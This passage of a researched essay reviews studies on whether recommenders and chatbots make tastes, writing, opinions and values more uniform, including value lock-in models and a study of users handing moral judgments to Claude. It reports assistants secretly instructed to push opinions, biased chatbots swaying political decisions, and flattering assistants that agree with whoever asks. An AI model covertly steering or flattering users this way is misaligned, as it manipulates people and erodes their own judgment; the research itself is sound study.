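After one waltz, the estimate for waltzes is 5.8, still below the 6 for ballads, so the service keeps playing ballads. A second waltz would have raised the estimate to 6.3 and put waltzes first, but the service never plays one. It does the same to everyone, so the whole town ends up listening to ballads.

Nobody's taste has changed in this example, so playing the same music to everyone is not evidence that people have come to want the same music. The service's predictions about ballads are exactly right, and the company sees no sign of a mistake. As Leek observes, a mediocre predictor of what people would love can become an excellent predictor of what they choose from the little it offers them.

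Leek's further argument that more data won't solve the problem goes too far, since the estimate would be 8.2 after sixteen waltzes. The service doesn't collect the data it needs, but it could by sometimes playing music that it predicts people will like slightly less. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach point out in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* that researchers usually test recommenders at a single moment, which is a bad way to detect a loop that gradually makes popular items more popular.

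The evidence that such loops have made culture more uniform is weak. Leek compared the restaurants and cafés on 640 London shopping streets and found that two streets chosen at random share almost half of their mix of cuisines. The streets with the fewest chains were the most distinctive, and some chains use predictive models to choose their sites. But the comparison covers only one point in time, so it can't show that the streets have become more alike, and chains were making streets look alike long before they had such models.

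### Can satisfying preferences justify a recommender?

Researchers often defend recommenders by saying that these systems learn what people prefer and provide it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that this defence has no coherent foundation. It assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer, so it needs a theory of how choices reveal preferences and which preferences matter for welfare. Khosrowi and Beck think that most research on recommenders lacks such a theory and relies on economic ideas that psychologists and philosophers have since discredited.

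The defence is weakest where the service has helped to form the preferences. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very effective at satisfying wants that it helped to create or narrow. If a music service has taught a listener to like jingles, the listener's pleasure in jingles is poor evidence that the service did them good, because there would be the same kind of evidence whatever it had taught them to like.

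Defenders of recommenders can reply that this describes a small part of what people want. In the experiments, using a different feed for weeks changed political attitudes slightly or not at all. If most of the wants a service satisfies existed already, satisfying them counts in its favour. Someone who has always loved waltzes, for example, benefits from discovering a hundred new ones through the service.

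This reply is convincing for people with settled tastes, but less so for a fourteen-year-old who gets nearly all their music from one service and has few earlier tastes for it to satisfy. The experiments can't support the reply in that case, because they tested adults' political views over a few weeks. Even for the waltz lover, the reply doesn't answer the rest of Khosrowi and Beck's objection. The service still has to infer what the listener prefers from what they play, and the students who would pay to be rid of TikTok show that people can keep using something they wish didn't exist.

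Defenders might add that music teachers also shape what their pupils enjoy, and that this doesn't discredit teaching. But other musicians can judge whether a teacher's pupils play well, by standards the teacher doesn't control. A recommender that its company judges only by users' responses has no such check. The company could add one by asking listeners what they hope to learn to like, then asking them after a month away from the service whether they are glad of what they learned to like.

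A music service that asked listeners what they valued would still have to decide how much their answers should count against plays and skips. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that designers can't avoid such decisions by letting users vote, because somebody has to choose what they vote on. If a company explained its choices, listeners could argue with them, as they could with a record shop clerk's recommendations.

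## Does working with chatbots make people's judgments more alike?

Millions of people ask the same few models to write for them, assess their work and say who was right in a quarrel, so some researchers expect them to end up with the same answers. Grimmett reports in *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California argued in March 2026 that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think, and that this could reduce humanity's collective wisdom.

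That argument covers several outcomes that can occur separately. Two people may write similar stories but disagree about everything else. They may come to share an opinion but hold it for different reasons. Or they may come to judge all stories by the same criteria but still disagree about particular ones. Only the last outcome concerns a shared standard, and researchers have studied it least.

### Better stories that resemble one another

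*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether AI makes people's writing more alike. The researchers asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers, set on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without AI. A second could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. About 88% of the writers who had the option asked for at least one idea.

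Another 600 people then rated about six stories each, without knowing which writers had had help. They rated the stories of writers who could ask for five ideas 8.1% more novel than those of unaided writers and 9.0% more useful, meaning suitable for the audience and likely to make a publishable book. A single idea helped less. Most of the benefit went to less creative writers, whom Doshi and Hauser identified by asking all the writers to name ten words as different from one another as possible.

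But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used software to turn each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close each list was to the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories covered a range of 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

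Each reader saw only a few of the stories, so the stories could seem more novel even though they were more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but readers as a group get less variety. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because every request for an idea on a given topic sent GPT-4 the same instruction. Writers who describe what they want in their own words might get more varied suggestions.

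Most later studies also found that AI use makes people's work more similar. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI. Their shorter paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation more similarity with AI. If similarity follows a bell curve, a typical piece of AI-assisted work is more similar to other work than about 63% of unassisted pieces are, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

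De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small, and they found no sign that it appears only because journals prefer striking results. It was larger when the task left people less freedom, so chatbots might make songs for a town's harbour festival more alike than songs on any subject the writers choose. The effect may also persist after people stop using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer think creative diversity is being reorganised, rather than that people have become less creative. They think the changes are hard to notice in any one case but add up when many people use similar systems.

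### Whose style do people converge on?

People can become more alike because one group adopts another's ways. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people from India and the United States writing tasks that drew on their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian writers to adopt Western styles, which changed both what they wrote and how they wrote it. The Americans also gained more efficiency from the suggestions. This looks more like one style replacing another than like the two converging. But this kind of experiment can't show whether Indian writers now consider the Western style better.

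AI can also remove traces of a writer's first language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote the abstracts of academic papers. The rewriting weakened signs of the writers' native languages, and this effect was larger than the difference between abstracts from before and after such models became available. The researchers treat it as an upper limit on AI's current effect, because most academics don't have AI rewrite everything.

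Changes in vocabulary offer some evidence from outside experiments. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the first halves of news sentences, up to 100,000 in each language, and compared the model's endings with the journalists'. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. The model overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

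Juzek then took the 20 words that the model overused most in each language and counted them in news from 2020–21 and 2023–24, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The average increase was 15.1%, whereas words that the model and journalists used about equally often became 4.5% less common.

The timing suggests that chatbots contributed, but doesn't prove it. Some of these words were already spreading slowly, and the mix of news sites in the collection changed over the years in ways that Juzek couldn't correct for. Twenty words are also a very small part of a language, and with 50 words the average increase falls to 9.9%. Juzek doesn't claim that languages have become more similar overall, and cites an earlier study of English news that found more chatbot vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

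Different chatbots also favour different words. Juzek's ranking of English words overused by the GPT model closely matched the ranking for an Anthropic model, with a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation with the ranking for a Google model was only 0.46. People who use different chatbots may therefore pick up somewhat different habits.

### Writing an opinion and coming to hold it

Word choice can change without anyone's opinions changing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant also affects opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that ran on the older model GPT-3 and suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to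 argue for social media in one group and against it in another. Among people who used the assistant, both the posts and the answers to a later survey shifted towards the assistant's side.

Jakesch and colleagues surveyed participants shortly after they wrote and didn't question them again weeks later, so any change in opinion may not have lasted even until the next morning. If Slovic is right that people often construct their preferences when asked, the participants may have based their answers on whatever arguments were fresh in their minds. The researchers also used an unusually pushy assistant to learn what such a system could do. Their software repeatedly prompted the model to take a particular side, even when the writer was arguing the opposite. They deliberately chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

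Later experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to writing assistants. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that seeing AI summaries above or among search results on four debated topics moved people's attitudes, intended behaviour and support for policies towards the summaries' position, compared with seeing no summary. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. Some of this shift may be ordinary learning, since a person who reads about a health risk has a reason to become more cautious.

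*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports similar results for politics. American Democrats and Republicans gave opinions on political topics and divided up a budget with the help of a chatbot that had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. Participants didn't know which chatbot they had, and the bias could influence their decisions. But the researchers chose little-known topics so that prior opinions would matter less, and people may be harder to influence on questions they have argued about for years.

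These experiments show that AI can change people's opinions without necessarily making them more alike. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, the two assistants pushed people in opposite directions. Even a single assistant might leave people's differences unchanged. Suppose four listeners rate a new song at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. If a chatbot's praise adds a point to every rating, the listeners like the song more but disagree just as much. If the chatbot moves everyone halfway towards 8, their ratings become 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the gap between the highest and lowest falls from 6 points to 3. To show convergence, researchers have to compare the spread of opinions as well as the average.

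People may also publish opinions that they don't hold. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), AI help in randomised trials changed the views and judgments people expressed and made their writing more alike. If Bicchieri is right about norms, this could weaken a shared standard by changing what people expect of one another. For example, if fifty people in a town let a chatbot add the same polite praise to their concert reviews, readers may conclude that the town now thinks a pleasant tune is enough to earn praise.

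### Letting an AI agent choose

People also use AI agents, systems that act for them, to pick films or book restaurants. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents choose more conventionally than the people they choose for.

Their first study used records of the pages that 1,000 American Facebook users followed, such as those of musicians and newspapers. For each user, the researchers made 50 pairs of pages the user followed and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick one from each pair. They ran it both as a generic agent, with no information about the user, and as a personalised agent, with the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a summary of the user's personality based on their Facebook posts. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random to get a fair sample of the user's own tastes.

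The table shows how the agents' picks differed from that sample, in standard deviations. Distinctiveness means choosing less popular pages. The last column measures how much the personalities of the pages' followers varied.

| | Distinctiveness | Variety of topics | Variety of followers' personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic agent | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Personalised agent | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |

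Both agents chose more popular pages, though the effects were small. Personalisation reduced that problem but narrowed the range of topics further. Suppose a listener plays waltzes 60% of the time, ballads 30% and fast songs 10%. An agent that always picks what the listener is most likely to want will play only waltzes, even though the listener will still differ from neighbours who love fast songs.

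In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. The generic agent's choices were far more conventional than theirs, by 2.2 standard deviations. The personalised agent's choices were 0.74 standard deviations less conventional than people's own, though less varied than the generic agent's. This counts against a general claim that AI pulls everyone towards the average. Matz told CBS News, in *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (2026), that language models predict the most likely next word or event and that "by definition, that's average". But the most likely choice for someone with unusual tastes may be an unusual film, if the model knows enough about that person.

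The second study also tested something closer to advice, with ChatGPT sorting the catalogue for some participants, with or without information about them, while others saw it in random order. Sorting made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. So Matz and colleagues' results are evidence about people who let AI choose for them, and give little reason to think that people who browse a list sorted by AI become more conventional. Ranking mattered more in the Music Lab, where visitors could also see what other people had chosen.

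### Asking a chatbot who is right

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which people let a chatbot make moral judgments for them, such as whether they were wrong to leave their partner. The four researchers, two of them at the AI company Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

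They call one of the risks "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that a person leaves moral judgments to the AI, so that its values could override their own. Anthropic gives these rates:

| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | about 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly relies on it to judge right and wrong | about 1 in 210 |
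| Severe | Systematically hands moral judgment over to it | about 1 in 2,100 |

Together these make up about one conversation in 50. Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, there would be about 48,000 daily. In the moderate and severe cases, users typically asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and got a confident verdict, often on the character of someone they knew. They rarely disputed it.

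Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in this sample in which a user had clearly adopted a judgment at odds with their own values. As they point out, this is weak evidence that such cases don't occur. They could detect one only if the user noticed and complained in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted might never notice.

Users seem to like these conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, the moderate and severe cases got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average, though, when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually suffered. Moderate and severe cases of all kinds, including those that involved false beliefs or actions, also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why, but people may have changed how they use Claude,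 or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The effect of all this on shared standards is harder to determine. If millions of people ask one model who is right, and it consistently puts honesty before loyalty, they may come to do the same. But a model that tends to agree with whoever is asking would have the opposite effect. The songwriter and the drummer could each describe the quarrel to the same chatbot and come away convinced that the other was "toxic". They would then have less reason to settle it by any standard they share. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations one at a time, so they couldn't tell whether the verdicts in different conversations agreed.

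Their definition of harm also leaves out shared standards. They regard values as personal, something each individual has to discover, and ask whether a person's judgments fit that person's own values. A town where everyone made authentic judgments that nobody else accepted would pass their test, even though it had lost its shared standard. Conversely, a listener who gave up a private prejudice because a chatbot reminded them of the town's idea of fairness might fail the test, although the shared standard had worked as it should.

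People have long asked friends, priests and advice columnists to judge their quarrels. But a friend may know both sides, and a columnist's readers can write in to object. Nobody else hears what a chatbot tells the songwriter, so nobody else can agree or object. By Hart's account, those reactions are part of what makes a rule a common standard.

### Do people come to rate work differently?

A direct test of whether AI changes a standard would measure how people rate work made without AI. Researchers could have one group read AI-assisted stories for a month and another read unassisted ones, then ask both to rate the same new stories and explain their ratings. If the first group marked stories down for lacking a plot twist and the second didn't, exposure to AI-assisted stories would have changed what readers count as good.

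Doshi and Hauser came closest to this when they asked readers whether each story had changed what they expected of future stories. The question drew on the literary theorist Hans Robert Jauss, who thought that original works change what readers expect from literature. Stories by writers who could ask for five AI ideas scored a quarter of a point higher than unaided ones on a nine-point scale, and nearly half a point higher for plot twists. Readers may therefore have started to expect more twists, but the researchers didn't ask how expectations had changed or check whether the change affected how people rated other stories.

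Readers liked the AI-assisted stories but still thought it mattered who had come up with the ideas, which suggests that some older standards have survived. When they learned, after rating the stories, which writers had used AI, they reduced those writers' claim to ownership by at least a quarter, though most still considered writing with AI ethical and a creative act.

Two of the writing studies suggest how exposure to AI text could affect people's judgments, though neither tested it. Juzek notes that people tend to find familiar wording easier to process and therefore more acceptable, so seeing the words chatbots use most every day might make those words sound right. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* also suggests that familiarity with AI text could gradually change writing norms.

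### Avoiding the chatbot's style

Familiarity can also make people tire of a style. Words such as "delve" spread quickly through scientific papers after ChatGPT appeared. Juzek cites evidence that the best-known of these words may have become less common after they drew public attention, while others that chatbots favour kept spreading. Writers seem to avoid the words they recognise as typical of chatbots and miss the rest.

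Some scholars of culture would expect this kind of avoidance. Alberto Acerbi, who studies how culture evolves, argued in *Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age* (2019) that people are wary about what they copy and from whom. The book appeared before ChatGPT, but its argument suggests that people won't simply absorb whatever a machine produces most often. A style that everyone can get for free may also lose its appeal to people who want to stand out, as Veblen's machine-made spoon did.

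Avoiding AI's style may itself become a shared standard. If an editor tells a writer that a paragraph reads like a chatbot's, and colleagues accept this as fair criticism, they have a new rule for judging prose. But the rule could be unfair. Juzek warns that AI-text detectors wrongly flag the work of non-native speakers more often, and that judging authorship by vocabulary risks stigmatising the way these speakers write. For example, an Indian applicant who has always written "additionally" could now lose a job because of that word.

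Uniform writing could help people produce something new. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI reduces variety within a field, but argues that it also puts knowledge into standard forms that people can more easily carry from one field to another. For example, a drummer who can't follow a treatise on Indian rhythm might understand a chatbot's plain summary and use it to play something their audience hasn't heard before. The experiments on stories don't test this theory, because they compare works of one kind. The theory also depends on people continuing to write the specialist works that chatbots summarize.

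## Can assistants that learn our values keep those values from changing?

The experiments on chatbots followed people for a short time, but somebody might use the same personal assistant for decades. It could form a picture of what they value and use it to advise them, choose their news and act for them. If their values started to change but the picture didn't, the assistant might hinder the change. Nobody has had such an assistant for long enough to study this directly, so researchers have used mathematical models instead.

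One concern is value lock-in, a state in which a set of values has become dominant and very hard to revise. Two models describe different ways this might happen. In one, assistants pull people back towards what they used to value. In the other, a chatbot repeats people's own opinions to them, and they mistake the repetition for new evidence.

### An assistant that remembers your old values

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a person's values as a list of numbers. One number is enough to see how their model works. Let V be how much a listener in the imaginary town values new songs over old ones, and let M be the assistant's estimate of V. Let E be the value that would serve the listener best in present circumstances. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the listener's current value:

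new M = M + λ(V − M)

The assistant's estimate and the listener's own experience both pull on the listener:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns, α is the strength of its pull, and w is how fast the listener learns from experience. The full model adds small random changes and a pull towards the average of the listener's friends.

The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge in a footnote that this isn't standard usage. People usually call an assistant well aligned if it does what its user wants. In this model, α measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them. The finding that stronger alignment leaves people worse off therefore means that they are worse off when the assistant pulls them harder towards their old values.

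Suppose that circumstances change at a steady speed v. Eventually V, M and E all move at that speed and stay the same distance apart. The assistant's estimate moves by λ(V − M) at each step, so V − M must equal v/λ. The listener moves by w(E − V) − α(V − M), which must also equal v. Putting the first result into the second gives the listener's lag:

E − V = (α + λ)v / (λw)

With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the lag is 0.08. Without the assistant's pull (α = 0), it is 0.04. These numbers have no real-world units, since a step could be a day or a year, but their ratio can still be interpreted. The assistant's pull multiplies the lag by 1 + α/λ, which is 2 here. If the assistant learned five times as fast (λ = 0.5), the lag would be 0.048.

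Tomašev and colleagues prove that any increase in α makes the long-run error larger, so the best fixed value of α is as close to zero as possible. This follows almost directly from their assumptions that the assistant always pulls the listener towards slightly outdated values and never tells the listener anything useful about what has changed. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to what the delay depends on than as evidence that assistants do harm.

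The doubling also depends on circumstances changing in a straight line. In the default simulations, E takes each step in a random direction, so it often reverses and people fall less far behind. If we leave out people's own random changes, the same rules give a typical lag of about 0.0085 with the assistant and 0.0064 without it, so the assistant increases the lag by about a third.

The assistant matters more after a sudden change. With the other settings at their defaults, the gap between V and E halves in about 14 steps if α is 0, 25 steps if it is 0.1, and 80 steps if it is 0.5. A theorem in the paper's appendix shows that the effects of a single shock always die away, so what the paper calls lock-in is a long delay in this model. The researchers describe people in one simulation with α at 0.5 as trapped in outdated values, but that run ended 120 steps after the change, when about 37%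 of the gap would still remain under these rules.

### The trust trap

People in the model use their assistant more when its estimate is close to their values. The probability of use is exp(−γ(V − M)²), where V − M is the gap between their values and its estimate, and γ is 5 by default. At the default settings the gap is 0.02, so people use the assistant 99.8% of the time, even though both their values and its estimate have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. People judge the assistant by how well it matches them, and it may match very well because it has kept their values from moving.

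Flattery makes the trap harder to escape, because an assistant that agrees with everything seems to understand its user better than it does. The trap also gets worse if the assistant filters what the user learns about the world. If half of what the user takes for experience is the assistant's estimate, the lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

Real listeners have ways out that the formula omits, such as comparing opinions with friends or noticing that the assistant keeps recommending bad concerts. The researchers acknowledge that people also choose assistants for their abilities, and may keep a capable one that understands them poorly.

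### From one listener to a whole town

Kanwal and Tran proposed governing how an individual user's preferences develop. Tomašev and colleagues extended the idea to populations, where people also influence one another.

Suppose the town has two neighbourhoods, the best value is +1 by the harbour and −1 on the hill, and circumstances no longer change. If the neighbourhoods influence each other with strength c, people by the harbour settle at w/(w + 2c). When w and c are both 0.05, people by the harbour settle at one third and people on the hill at minus one third. As c grows, both neighbourhoods approach zero, which is the average of the two best values and suits neither neighbourhood.

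The paper calls this "normative mode collapse", but assistants don't cause it. Once circumstances stop changing, each assistant's estimate catches up with its user's values and the pull disappears, which is why α is missing from the formula. The same model can produce narrowing or fragmentation, depending on the social network. When the simulated people reconnected every ten steps to the ten others most like them, they sorted into separate clusters.

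Assistants do make people more alike if their developers give them values of their own, as some AI companies do by publishing principles for their chatbots. Suppose that a fixed set of values at zero also pulls on every assistant's estimate, with strength k. Even if the neighbourhoods never meet, people by the harbour then settle at

w / (w + αk/(λ + k))

With k at 0.1 and the other settings at their defaults, this is one half. Two groups of strangers would have moved halfway towards the same point because the same company made their assistants.

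A further extension lets institutions follow people's values. The town's dance hall, for example, might book whatever its audience currently likes. If institutions respond to people with strength κ, then circumstances change at speed

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

With κ at 0.05, this is half of v without the assistants' pull and a third of v with it. The assistants slow the audience, the audience slows the hall, and the hall then gives the audience less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". But most of the slowdown in this example happens without any assistants, because institutions that listen to people are delayed when those people are.

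### Letting people change

The proposed remedy is an assistant whose pull on its user weakens when the user falls behind. In the paper's rule, the strength of the pull, α, falls faster when (V − E)² is larger and gradually returns to normal once the user has caught up. In a simulation of a sudden change, weakening the pull wasn't enough. The assistant's estimate stayed near the old values, so the user began to slip back when the pull returned. Raising λ while weakening the pull largely prevented this.

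To follow the rule, an assistant would have to know how far its user is from the best values. The researchers accept that it would need a substitute signal, but choosing one is most of the problem. If the signal is the user's satisfaction, the assistant might never leave room for change in someone who has learned to be content with very little. If the company chooses the signal, it decides when people are ready to change.

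Faster learning also has a danger. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who form beliefs by averaging their friends' beliefs with the output of an AI system trained on everyone's beliefs. If the system updates too quickly, it keeps relearning beliefs it has just shaped, so no range of weights on different people's beliefs reliably improves what people learn across the situations considered. With slower updating, such a range can exist.

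This conflicts less with the remedy than it seems to, because the system that updates too quickly serves a whole population, while the remedy is an assistant that learns from one person. Acemoglu and colleagues found that systems trained on a single community or topic improve learning even when they update quickly. A personal assistant might therefore be able to learn fast from its user, while a model that millions share should probably learn more slowly.

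### Hearing your own opinion back

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how a shared chatbot could make a whole population certain of something false. Suppose a hundred listeners use cheap meters to measure how loud a dance hall is, then report their estimates to a chatbot, which combines them and announces the result. Each listener treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that listener reported. Everyone becomes more confident and reports again, and the chatbot counts the same readings a second time.

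In the model, confidence is precision, which is one divided by the variance of a person's estimate. The chatbot gives each person's reported confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's reported confidence a weight of λ₂. (These weights are unrelated to the learning rate λ in the other model.) N is the number of participants including the chatbot, so there are N − 1 people.

If everyone's confidence rises by one unit, the chatbot's rises by (N − 1)λ₁. When it reports back, each person's confidence rises by another (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is less than 1, the echo fades, new measurements eventually outweigh it, and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If the product is greater than 1, the echo grows exponentially, while new measurements add the same amount of real evidence each round. The earliest readings then overwhelm all the later ones, and the estimate settles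 on a wrong value with probability one. The threshold is therefore

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

With a hundred people, weights of just over 0.1 in each direction are enough to cross it.

"Wrong" here means only that the estimate never becomes exactly right. If each meter is typically off by 10 decibels and the errors are independent, an estimate based on the first readings of a hundred people will typically be off by about 1 decibel. The worse problem is that people would become far too sure of their estimate and ignore a better meter when somebody bought one.

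The threshold isn't necessarily easier to cross in a large population either. As Qiu and colleagues note, people may be influenced less by a poll of five million strangers than by a talk with five friends, and a chatbot might similarly give each user less weight as the number of users grows. If it gives each of its N − 1 users a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to give the chatbot's reported belief more weight than their own. Fact-checking, and anything the chatbot learns from sources other than its users, would also work against lock-in.

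### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated a hundred people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano. A second copy of the model played an expert, whose opinions secretly came from the group. The group discussed four topics from an internet debating forum, such as whether a shrinking population would benefit future generations. On all four, its members converged on a view near one end of the scale. The pattern held over eight runs.

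The instructions probably contributed to this. They told the simulated people that the expert was knowledgeable, forbade them to call an issue complex, and required them to take an unambiguous stance. Language models also vary in how they behave in such groups. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that disagreement fell in every group of AI agents that heard from a mixed panel, but by very different amounts. With some models, the agents were best described as staying partly anchored to their first opinion, and with another, as moving towards the extremes.

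People may resist convergence more than language models do. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks of people, of AI agents and of both. The human network kept the widest range of opinions, and the mixed one ended up the least polarised. But the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so chance could explain the difference.

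Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and sorted these concepts into a tree, in which "waltz" and "tango" might share a small branch. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts drawn from it at random usually shared only a very large branch. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

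Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in users' messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5. The diversity of all concepts fell with both models, but it rose with GPT-3.5 when the researchers removed repetitive messages that had probably come from software. They suggest that people may have been discovering new uses for chatbots.

The more distinctive test used the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If new versions feed users' ideas back to them, diversity should start to fall faster at those dates. On the main measure, it did after all three switches in the data. In a separate analysis of the heaviest users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

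Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. A new version can do new things, which may change what people ask for. We also can't tell from the data whether the new versions had learned anything from users like these. The measure also records what people talk about, not what they think. A conservative and a liberal who both ask about abortion mention the same concept, and a group that disagrees about one topic would score as less diverse than a group that agrees about many.

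### Both models assume a right answer

Each model has a target that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. In one it is the best set of values for the circumstances, and in the other it is the true value of some quantity. This target is why people in the models can count as late or mistaken.

If the target is removed from the first model by setting w to zero, the listener and the assistant move towards each other and stop at (λV + αM)/(λ + α), where V and M are their starting positions. For example, if the listener's value has moved from 0 to 1 while the assistant's estimate is still 0, and α equals λ, both end up at 0.5. This reverses half of the listener's change, but without a target, nothing in the equations makes that good or bad.

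So neither model can by itself show a loss of comparison, because anyone who knew the target could always rank the town's old and new values or beliefs by their distance from it. They are better suited to showing freezing, which appears as delay, and narrowing, which appears as falling diversity.

The assumption also makes every delay look harmful. Tomašev and colleagues admit that their model doesn't distinguish healthy changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights protections. When a change is harmful, an assistant that reminded people of what they used to believe might be valuable. They compare learning only from past preferences to giving past selves all the weight in Pettigrew's method, but giving past selves no weight would also be a mistake.

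*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which some people are selfish and others cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. Each kind of preference spreads if the people who hold it do better materially. A "moral AI" limits what its user can do, so others can trust the user to cooperate. This encourages cooperation at first, but it also gives selfish people a material advantage, so cooperative preferences become rarer and eventually nobody uses the moral AI. Letting people refuse to deal with one another can prevent this. The model doesn't define any values as correct, so it can predict which preferences will survive but not whether their survival is an improvement.

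Both models of lock-in also leave out shared standards. People average one another's values or beliefs, but nobody criticises others or expects anything of them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) comes somewhat closer, because it separates the opinion a person holds from the opinion others perceive after an AI system has rewritten a post or added context to it. This is one way people could form false expectations of their neighbours, as Bicchieri's theory would suggest.

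### What would have to be measured

The assistant's learning speed, λ, is probably the easiest setting to estimate, since a company can check how soon its assistant's answers change after a user's views do. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) tracked changes in both people's and chatbots' stances in an experiment with 266 people. Some read a fixed statement on a controversial topic, while others debated the topic with a standard or personalised chatbot. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's stance moved considerably towards theirs. Personalisation made both shifts larger.

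If α is small compared with λ, as these conversations might suggest, assistants would delay changes in people's values very little. But the pull could be stronger on other questions or build up with use. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgments that persisted for 14 days. Neither experiment measured α, which is a pull towards the user's past values rather than towards a position the chatbot argues for.

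To estimate α, researchers could recruit people whose lives are changing, such as new students or new parents. They would give half of them an assistant with years of memories about them and the other half the same assistant with its memory wiped, then measure how much more slowly the first group's values changed. A third group without assistants would help to estimate w. No survey could measure E, because someone would first have to decide which values are best.

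The second model is easier to test on questions that have a true answer. To estimate λ₂, researchers could compare how far people move towards a chatbot's answer with how far they move after equally good evidence from elsewhere. To test for double counting, they could tell half the participants that the answer partly reflects the participants' own earlier opinions, and see whether those people discount it. *Martingale Score* (2025), which studies language models, suggests another check. If someone weighs evidence properly, their present view shouldn't predict which way they will move next. So if people who lean towards one side reliably lean further that way after talking to a chatbot, something other than the evidence is moving them.

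Only developers can readily measure λ₁. They can change some of the feedback they train on and see how much the next version changes. They could also give each new version to randomly chosen users first, which would separate its effects from those of other events at the time. Outside researchers could run smaller trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, as Qiu and colleagues propose.

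## What happens to a standard when it is turned into a score?

To serve people's values, an AI system needs them in a form a computer can process, and developers usually use numbers. Magazines, universities and governments turned standards into numbers long before chatbots existed, so there is some evidence about how people respond to this.

### Why numbers win

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who let the step counts on their Fitbit wristbands determine what they did on a long European holiday with friends. They skipped operas and cancelled dinners because they hadn't walked enough. Steps were the only part of the holiday that came with a number, and Nguyen doubts that the couple ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

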